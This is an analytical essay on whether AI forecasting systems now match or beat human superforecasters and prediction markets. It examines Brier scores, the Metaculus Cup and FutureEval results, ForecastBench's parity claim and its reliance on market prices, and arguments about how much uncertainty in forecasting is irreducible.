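# Whether forecasting stays possible and useful once AI predicts better than people

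## The claims at issue and how forecasts are scored

By late 2026, AI systems that read the news, gather data and assign probabilities to future events performed about as well as the best human forecasters on the standard tests. In September, one of them became the first machine to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and machines answer the same questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

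In this field, a forecast gives the probability that a stated outcome will happen by a stated date, so that anyone can later check it against what happened. The prospect of AI that forecasts better than people has raised two different worries: that the future will become impossible to forecast, and that it will be pointless for people to try.

One claim is that forecasting will become impossible because nobody, or at least no unaided person, can foresee a world shaped by superior machines. This claim long predates such machines. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence as a point where "our old models must be discarded". *Event horizon thesis*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the usual comparison: people can see no further past that point than past the edge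 of a black hole.

One claim is that human forecasting becomes pointless because a human forecast has no use once a better one exists. This is more a mood in the industry than a worked-out argument. Dan Schwarz, co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the firm's in-house human forecaster is "not secure in his job" and knows that the machines will surpass him.

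One question shows how much the two claims differ. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system, a language model with search tools and a fixed research procedure, took five minutes, cost him $8 and gave 7%. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments) gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. Someone who holds the pointless claim will ask why anybody should pay the human next time, while someone who holds the impossible claim will distrust all three forecasts, because by 2040 AI may have changed medical research beyond recognition. FutureSearch's explanation included a similar caveat, describing halving colds as a very high bar "without transformative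 AI acceleration". Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

The claim that human forecasting will become pointless assumes that machines can forecast the world well, while the claim that forecasting will become impossible assumes that the world has become hard to forecast. If the second claim means that nobody can forecast such a world, machines included, it undercuts the first, because there would be no better forecast than the human one. If it means only that unaided people can't, the two claims are compatible. It is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out a similar mistake in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that a person who extrapolates Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 cannot also hold that nothing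 past that point is foreseeable.

The two claims could also come true at different times. Machines could forecast next year's elections much better than people do well before anything makes the 2040s unpredictable. Or machines might level off near human accuracy because little predictable error remains. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* treats this as one of two live possibilities. Human forecasts would then be slower and more expensive than the machines' but not much worse.

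### Five arguments

The first three arguments below support the impossible claim, the last two the pointless claim.

1. Smarter agents cannot be predicted. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be a superintelligence, as LessWrong puts the argument, and people are not.
2. Future knowledge cannot be predicted. What people know shapes what they do, and to predict a discovery in full is already to have made it; the best-known version comes from the philosopher Karl Popper.
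3. Forecasts change what they forecast. Once people act on a probability, the event may become more or less likely, and customers of the start-up Mantic already use its AI forecasts when they make trading decisions, as The Straits Times reports.
4. A worse forecast is useless beside a better one. If the machine's probability is the more accurate, a decision maker who lets a human forecast pull her away from it only adds error.
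5. Planning can wait for better forecasters. If a machine will soon answer cheaply a question at which people can only guess today, the effort that goes into today's guess is wasted; Schwarz expects that by 2030 present-day decision-making will look like "complete Stone Age thinking".

### How a forecast gets a score

The Brier score is the usual measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0.

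Suppose two forecasters are asked whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by the end of March. One says 70%, the other says 90%, and the bill passes. The first scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the second (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Had the bill failed, they would have scored 0.49 and 0.81, so the bolder forecaster risked a worse score. A person who says 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster who contributes nothing.

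| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column shows why exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term disappears only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe. The first term remains however honest or skilled they are. It is the simplest example of irreducible uncertainty, the error that even the best possible forecaster would make with the information available.

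Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About one in twenty of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 95% will fail to happen, so a single miss proves very little. Good calibration is not enough by itself. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which days are more likely to be wet, and her Brier score averages 0.21. A second forecaster can pick out two days in seven on which the chance of rain is 80%, and knows that on the other five it is 10%. She is just as well calibrated, but her average score is better, at 0.11, because she can tell wet days from dry ones in advance. This ability is called discrimination or resolution.

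Superforecasters stand out on this ability. Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, the Hindustan Times reports. (The company Good Judgment reserves the word for forecasters whom it has certified itself.)

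These numbers mean little unless we know which questions they cover. Correctly predicting every sunrise shows no skill, as Astral Codex Ten points out, while a mediocre score on very hard questions may show a lot. For example, *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives superforecasters' Brier score as 0.096 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and other work, gives 0.081 in one place and 0.111 in another. A change in the superforecasters' skill can't explain the difference, because the Institute last asked them for predictions in 2024. Presumably the figures cover different sets of questions or are adjusted differently for difficulty.

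Small gaps between scores on the same set of questions can matter. *Foresight Arena* reports scores of about 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was equally sure on every question would get the first score at about 86% confidence and the second at about 89%. That difference is a real advantage over hundreds of questions, but luck can easily outweigh it over fifty or so, the length of a Metaculus Cup.

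Contest organisers have two main ways of keeping the comparison fair. The first is to compare the two sides only on questions that both answered. Metaculus (2026) does this in FutureEval, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters that it launched in February. In the spring tournament, the bots faced 297 scored questions, but a panel of ten professional forecasters (whom Metaculus calls Pros) answered only 99 of them, so Metaculus compared the two sides on those 99. It reports a head-to-head score, in which zero means that the two sides did equally well. The second way is to estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores, as the Forecasting Research Institute has to do when new AI systems answer questions that its superforecasters never saw. Since March 2026 the Institute has published its results as a Brier Index, which converts the Brier score into a percentage. Good Judgment's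 *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that perfect foresight scores 100%, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%, and the conversion doesn't change the rankings.

### What "better than people" could mean

Even with an agreed scoring method, the date when AI starts to predict better than people can shift by more than a year depending on which people it is compared with. In February 2026, Metaculus projected from a single trend that AI models would pass its community of users by April 2026 and its Pro forecasters by mid-2027.

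Whether an AI predicts better than people depends heavily on whether it is compared with one person or a crowd. Suppose one forecaster says 60%, another says 90%, and the event happens. They score 0.16 and 0.01, which averages 0.085. Their average forecast, 75%, does better, scoring 0.0625. The squared error of the average forecast always equals the average of the squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts, so a crowd beats its average member whenever its members disagree. The median, which most platforms use, tends to behave the same way but carries no such guarantee. A machine can therefore beat nearly every individual and still lose to the group. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained on these grounds that the headline comparison set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters.

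The complaint is partly fair, but machines can form teams too, which may change the answer again. On the same 99 questions in the spring tournament, a team of the ten best bots finished almost level with the team of ten Pros, though nine of those Pros individually outscored every bot. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because a ranking of many individuals is more likely to misplace someone by chance.

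Forecasters can also be compared with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar sells for 30 cents, the price amounts to a forecast of about 30%, because a trader who believed the chance was 40% would expect to gain ten cents on each contract and would keep buying until the price rose. Market prices are hard to beat. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August, including the superforecaster median, had demonstrably done better than the market prices that came with the questions, after allowing for the number of tests. Most questions have no market, however, because few people will bet on a matter of narrow interest.

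It is also unclear what should count as a human forecast now. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose writer works with Preseen, notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 participants in which access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28%. If AI is compared with people who use AI, the human standard rises as AI improves. On ForecastBench, the human standard stays fixed, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with human predictions from 2024. Good Judgment has its own forecasters' reputation to defend, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concedes that the statistical link to the 2024 predictions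 grows less reliable with time, and the Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

The range of questions may matter more than any of this. Tournaments favour questions that events settle within weeks or months, because organisers want results and competitors want prizes without a long wait. The spring FutureEval, for instance, asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put AI systems level with top humans or ahead of them on traditional questions of this sort. It was still open whether the same held for the other kinds the essay lists, which are conditional forecasts (how likely one event is if another happens), causal forecasts (what difference an action would make), forecasts of AI progress itself, and forecasts over decades. Vinge's claim is about a world that AI has transformed,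 possibly decades from now, and an AI system could win every future Metaculus Cup without being tested on questions about such a world.

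## Whether AI already forecasts better than people

On the standard tests, AI systems forecast roughly as well as the best people, but not better, and only on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. The dispute over it is largely about how many questions are needed to distinguish skill from luck, and how much of the AI systems' accuracy comes from repeating market prices.

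### The Metaculus Cup and the role of luck

AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the summer 2026 Cup, which ended on 5 September, and people finished third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast the price of Brent crude, whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and other questions. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This is the latest Cup with a result, as the autumn one runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

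An amateur's victory over well-funded firms may mean that good forecasting systems are now easy to build, or that about fifty questions are too few to rank skilled entrants. A short calculation supports the second explanation.

When two forecasters answer the same fifty questions, the gap between them is the average difference between their Brier scores on each question. The more those differences vary from question to question, the more luck can affect the average. If their standard deviation is 0.15 (an assumed figure), the standard error of the average is 0.15/√50, or about 0.021. A gap has to be about twice that, roughly 0.04, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench is only about 0.025, so a contest as short as the Cup would often fail to separate even those two groups.

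The number of questions needed rises with the square of the precision wanted:

| True gap in Brier score | Questions before a gap this size stands out | Seasons needed at 99 questions a season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 56 | 1 |
| 0.025 | about 144 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 900 | 9 |
| 0.005 | about 3,600 | 36 |

The last column uses the number of questions that Metaculus's professional forecasters shared with the bots in spring 2026. At three seasons a year, confirming a gap of 0.01 would take three years, and by then the bots would have changed. Even with 900 questions, a test would detect a real gap of 0.01 only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly twice as many questions.

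Luck matters more when a winner is picked out afterwards. If 300 equally skilled people entered a fifty-question contest scored in this way, the luckiest would typically finish about 0.04 ahead of the average entrant. This is only an illustration, because the Cup uses a different scoring rule. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence than one winner would be, although systems built on similar language models tend to make similar errors and so can be lucky together. Good results over several seasons would be stronger evidence still, and there are signs of such a run. Preseen's system came third in the spring Cup, and in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. But its writer, who works with Preseen, regards such placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

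The Cup also has two features that favour machines. First, its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, since the $5,000 prize pool gives top professionals little reason to spend four months on it. Second, it awards the most points to entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest, which rewards updating as soon as news arrives. A bot can check the news every hour, which a person would find tedious. This advantage is real and useful to customers, but it comes partly from diligence.

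### Bots against professionals

FutureEval, Metaculus's ongoing comparison, avoids several of these problems because it includes professionals and gives them enough time. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from those set for the bots. The Pros had three days for each question, could read one another's forecasts, and could argue in the comments. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots with the best results on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

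To compare the two teams on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, lists the scores since the comparison began. The third column below converts each score into a probability to give a rough sense of its size.

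| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for what happened where the Pros gave 50% | Pros ahead by more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 45% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 46% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 42% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 41% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50% | No |

Nearly all of the improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but Wilson finds the change far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). The summer score is also less precise. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots may have been slightly better or slightly worse than the Pros.

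Individual Pros still did well, taking the top four places in a joint ranking with individual bots and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. The bots drew level only as a well-chosen team. Adding members helps a crowd only if the new members are reasonably good, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the best ten had done in 2024.

These bots are also more elaborate than what most people mean by asking an AI. In the spring tournament, the best bot that only gave a language model a news summary and a standard prompt came 18th of 173. The best bots also do several rounds of research and combine many forecasts. Metaculus projected in February that AI models would pass its Pros by mid-2027, but it was extrapolating from models run with a standard prompt, which explains how specialised systems could draw level a year before that date. Astral Codex Ten puts general-purpose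 models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

### ForecastBench and the parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses far more questions but much older human forecasts. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling in templates from databases on topics such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One from September 2025 asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of that month. The Institute scores the two groups separately and averages the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that models can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them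 when the models make their forecasts.

The Institute said in July 2026 that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and chooses a final probability. The Institute's one-sided test comparing Cassi's accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, also too high to rule out equal accuracy.

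A high p-value is weak support for parity, because a test with too little data can produce one even when the two sides differ. The Institute is fairly careful about this, noting that the margins of error overlap heavily, that results may change as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than AI superiority.

The case for AI is strongest on dataset questions, where AI systems had matched the superforecasters by May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only these questions. The Institute doesn't find this very surprising, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. It gives more weight to market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters'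 median forecast on market questions.

But the human sample in that comparison is very small. According to Dominus, the pseudonymous analyst who examined ForecastBench's market scores in August, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems had answered up to 3,076 market questions, none of them among those 57. To compare them, the Institute takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the market's score on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, compared with −0.0220 for Cassi. The gap is less than 0.005, and combining the margins of error that Dominus gives for each side yields about 0.024 either way, so Cassi's higher rank is almost no evidence that it forecasts better.

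Good Judgment replied within days. It sells human forecasts, but it also uses AI, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining the two. Besides objecting to the age of the human forecasts, Good Judgment said the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in, and a randomised trial in the original Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals.

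The age of the baseline is a serious problem, because AI systems and the superforecasters have never answered the same market questions. The objection that the superforecasters worked alone is weaker, because the Institute uses the median of their forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a crowd even without discussion. FutureEval also offers a partial check, since its Pros are current and can confer, and the bots still drew level with them. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. That fairly described most of the results up to mid-2025, but the two seasons since have made it out of date.

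By early December, the Institute had apparently published no results from the new superforecaster round it had planned for the autumn.

### How much comes from the market price

Good Judgment's other main objection was that the models might be copying market prices. Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. The Institute had reported that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A model that repeats the market price can score well without doing its own forecasting.

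Dominus calculated how such copying would score on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. In August, an entrant who submitted every market price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than 70.9, so most AI systems on it would have done at least as well on market questions by copying the price.

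A stricter version of the analysis covers 527 entries with at least fifty resolved market questions each. Dominus repeatedly resampled each entry's questions to see how far luck could have moved its score, then corrected for running 527 tests, since some entries will seem to beat the market by chance. After this correction, 442 entries were clearly worse than the market and none were clearly better. Without the correction, only two seemed clearly better, Cassi and the superforecaster median. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 85 or so entries that were not clearly worse than the market.

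Dominus describes 442 as the number of forecasters who did worse than the price they "were handed", but the Institute's adjustment uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. That later price is more accurate. Over 3,175 questions it had a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the price shown. Someone who copied the price shown would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the later price, and over enough questions the test would count this as a loss. So 442 probably overstates how many entries did worse than the price they were shown, and the top entries also faced a harder test than Dominus's description suggests. The Institute told Dominus that the later price is the right comparison because entrants with search tools can look it up, which is reasonable.

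Dominus also argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out beforehand. Without the correction, both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human baseline from the start, but much less well for Cassi. The Institute named Cassi in July because it already led this leaderboard, mostly on the same questions, and the correction is meant to account for choosing the best of several hundred entries. Cassi may well be better than the market, but confirming this requires new questions.

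Because the author is pseudonymous, readers have to judge the analysis by what others can check. It agrees with the Institute's own publications on the p-values, the number of market questions in a round, the equal weight of the two groups and the fifty-day wait before an entry joins the main leaderboard. The conversion of the superforecasters' raw score to their published 75.6 is also correct. The count of 442 has no similar confirmation and depends on Dominus's own resampling, though the method is public.

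A system can forecast close to the market price without copying it. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will give a similar number on those. But only 9 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.99 with the market price, so GPT-4.5 was an extreme case.

ForecastBench gives a better idea of how much the market price matters, because the Institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus found that they typically scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, the models were less accurate than the price alone, so their own reasoning made their forecasts worse than if they had copied it. These are plain models without the research tools of a system like Cassi, whose makers have not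 published a comparable test. The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

Comparing Brier Index scores from different dates can mislead, because the Institute recalculates the scale as new questions resolve. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and the outcomes stayed the same. But recalculating the scale can't reverse the order of two entries on a given day, so it doesn't explain how Cassi came to rank first.

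### Can anyone beat the market?

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared human and AI forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions with the market's. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper ran an AI system on past decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep later information from reaching the model. The AI matched the market but did not beat it, because it relied heavily on trackers of market prices, according to the explanation it produced before the April 2026 meeting.

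Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90% before rising back into line. The Fed did cut, but the three scores barely differ: a forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0, one of 93% about 0.005, and one of 89% about 0.012. With eight scheduled Fed meetings a year, the whole test covers little more than a dozen decisions, and most were easy to foresee by the time they came. The finding about the AI's reasoning is more informative than the scores, because a system that starts from the market's forecast will tend to be wrong when the market is wrong.

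After the American elections in November, Good Judgment published another comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Its superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. These scores provisionally assume that the Democrat would win Alaska. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. He won, and that race accounts for about 40% of the superforecasters' lead. Had he lost, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The races were also not independent. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about the Democrats in Ohio and Michigan too, so a strong Democratic result nationally would have helped their relative scores in all three races. The result is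 respectable for the human forecasters, but the lead is slight, and the comparison included no AI system.

### The questions behind the results

Rough parity is therefore limited to questions with precise wording, plenty of public information and an answer within months. Even within that range, easier questions account for much of the result. When Good Judgment reviewed ForecastBench in April, only a fraction of its questions had resolved, and most of those were dataset questions or had short deadlines. When market odds leave little doubt about the answer, no forecaster has much room to show skill. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market on questions where the odds are most uncertain, and these are a minority of the total.

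Good Judgment also complains that the benchmark's questions are not the ones decision makers ask. The Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases would help a great deal with both. The complaint doesn't apply to every market question, since no database can settle whether India and Pakistan will fight, but it weakens the Institute's claim that this half of the benchmark tests judgement about novel events. Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It has called for an open contest in which public and private decision makers propose the questions, the deadlines vary, and people and machines keep updating their forecasts.

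AI that is roughly as accurate as human forecasters may already be good enough for buyers with ordinary short-range questions. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch's AI costs a few dollars and takes a few minutes. At those prices, AI doesn't have to be more accurate than people to win most of the business.

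There is much less evidence beyond that. About a year before Astral Codex Ten spoke to its staff, the Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. For forecasts over several years, there is mostly opinion. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better there, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

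## How much more accurate any forecaster could become

The closer people already are to the limit of what anyone could predict, the less difference better machines can make, even if they win every forecasting contest. If people fall far short of that limit, much of what now looks like chance is predictable, and better machines may learn to predict it. Nobody knows where the limit lies for world events in general. It clearly differs a lot between subjects, and in some of them even vastly better information would let forecasters predict only slightly further ahead.

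Irreducible uncertainty limits how accurate any forecaster can become, and its size depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by the end of March. After reading everything the undecided members have said in public, she might raise that to 85%. If she could also learn what the party leaders have agreed in private, she might raise it to 95%. The remaining doubt comes from events that this information wouldn't reveal, such as three supporters falling ill on the day of the vote. For a forecaster who can't talk to the leaders, uncertainty about their private agreement is irreducible too.

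More thought can improve a forecast, but even a perfect reasoner would be limited by the data it had. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lists four things that determine how well an ideal reasoner predicts: how exactly it calculates, how fast it calculates, what it believed before seeing any data, and the data themselves. Calculation can't get better than perfect, hardware limits speed, and an ideal reasoner can improve its starting beliefs only by learning from data. Benthall concludes that a machine can't become a much better forecaster just by rewriting its own software, and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. This underrates how much real forecasters could gain from thinking better, since superforecasters predict more accurately than the general public even when both can read the same news.

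Existing scores don't show how accurate forecasts could become. Luck aside, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.096 on ForecastBench shows only that the best possible score is 0.096 or lower. If it is 0.09, a perfect machine would lead by 0.006, and on the assumptions used earlier for the Metaculus Cup, it would take about 2,500 questions to distinguish that lead from luck. Anyone claiming that human forecasts are pointless would then have to argue from their cost. If the best possible score is 0.03, accuracy alone would be a strong reason to prefer the machine. But the world would also be much more predictable than it seems today, which would count against the view that forecasting is about to become impossible.

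### The case that people are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think people's main handicap is speed, which matters enormously in chess, where long sequences of fast calculation are rewarded, but matters little in most real-world tasks. They believe most of the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible, so people are already close to the minimum.

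The prediction is hard to test because Narayanan and Kapoor put no number on "meaningfully". They also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja proposed a firmer test, which AI systems would pass by outperforming superforecasters or by achieving a lower Brier score than platforms such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions. Khoja gave AI a 60% chance of passing by the end of November 2026. That date has passed, and the rough parity found by Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute is not a clear pass. Even a pass would not have refuted Narayanan and Kapoor outright, because Khoja's test compares AI with people working without AI help, while their prediction allows people some automation.

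Both sides should expect parity at this stage, because a system that will end up far ahead of people has to catch up with them first. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) offers older evidence that accuracy has a nearby limit. The study measured how much more accurate prediction markets were than methods anyone could set up in an afternoon, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Its simple football model starts from the 58% of games that home teams win, then adds half the difference between the two teams' winning rates over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 75% of its games and the visitors 37.5%, the model gives the home team a 77% chance. The film model uses the number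 of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before release.

| Prediction | Typical error of a crude average | Typical error of the simple model | Typical error of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points difference in football games | 14.5 points | 13.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Chance of a home win in baseball (always saying 50% gives an error of 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
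| A film's opening-weekend takings | a factor of 6.7 | a factor of 2.0 | a factor of 1.9 |

The errors are root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared error), and those for films are converted from the published logarithmic scale. On the published scales, the market was 3% more accurate than the simple model for football and 6% more accurate for films. Using a couple of easily found facts about a film removed most of the error, and adding the combined knowledge of thousands of traders removed very little more.

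A small gap in accuracy between two methods can mean that both are close to the limit, or that both lack the same information. Goel and colleagues partly addressed this by testing whether knowing which teams were playing could improve on the football market's forecast. It could not, so the market had not overlooked anything obvious. But that result is only weak evidence of what a far more capable analyst might learn from injury reports or video of past games. In a short summary with the same title, Goel (2010) acknowledged that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields, or that a small advantage might matter more there.

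Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, now applies its lesson much more widely. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), he argues that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, so AI will become only slightly better than the best people. In a footnote, he limits this claim to the next couple of years and concedes that "all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence. If the remaining error were truly irreducible, a superintelligence could not remove it either, so his argument is about what the next few generations of AI will manage. He also denies that a plateau in forecasting would support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of AI, since he expects machines to far surpass people at most other things.

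### How much room there may be

Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately make it unpredictable, using salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The football markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than the 0.25 baseline. Metaculus's professional forecasters, whose questions are mostly about geopolitics, have already beaten that baseline by 0.13, about three times the improvement that the football result would suggest was possible.

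Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the football comparison using only games between winning and losing teams, and the markets' errors were still just 0.3 to 0.5 points smaller than the simple model's. Alexander doesn't find this convincing, because the contrast with geopolitics is so large. He is right that the football figure doesn't apply to geopolitics. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about the uncertainty that remains after the professionals have made their forecasts, and the contrast shows only how much they have removed. Many geopolitical questions are easy. Anyone can give a 1% chance to an American attack on Canada next month, and each such answer avoids almost all of the 0.25 error that a 50% forecast would have. The professionals' remaining error of about 0.12 could still be mostly due to chance.

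To estimate how much more accurate than people a forecaster could become, Alexander uses a rough scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, Metaculus's professionals score 35 and perfect foresight happens to score about 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how high the best possible AI could score. He illustrates each guess by imagining a prediction market with a price of 50% on an event that will happen, and working out what probability the AI would give on average.

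| Assumption about the remaining gain | Best possible AI's score | Its average forecast | Its Brier score on such questions, if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the gain from a simple sports model to a market | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| As large as Samotsvety's lead over the professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Three times Samotsvety's lead, by analogy with chess | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

The chess analogy uses handicaps to measure differences in skill. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, starting the computer one pawn down would have given the human the advantage again. The best programs can now give away 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three, which he estimates is worth about three times the gap between the champion and an average grandmaster.

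An average of 54% can come from individual forecasts that are much further from 50%. Suppose the AI forecasts 64% on half of the questions priced at 50% and 36% on the other half, and is well calibrated. Its forecasts will average 54% on the events that happen and 46% on those that don't. Similarly, an average of 62% could come from forecasts of about 75% and 25%. The last column of the table is calculated this way, with 0.25 as the market's own score. Even the smallest gain, 0.02, is close to the 0.025 gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench, though that gap covers easy questions as well as toss-ups.

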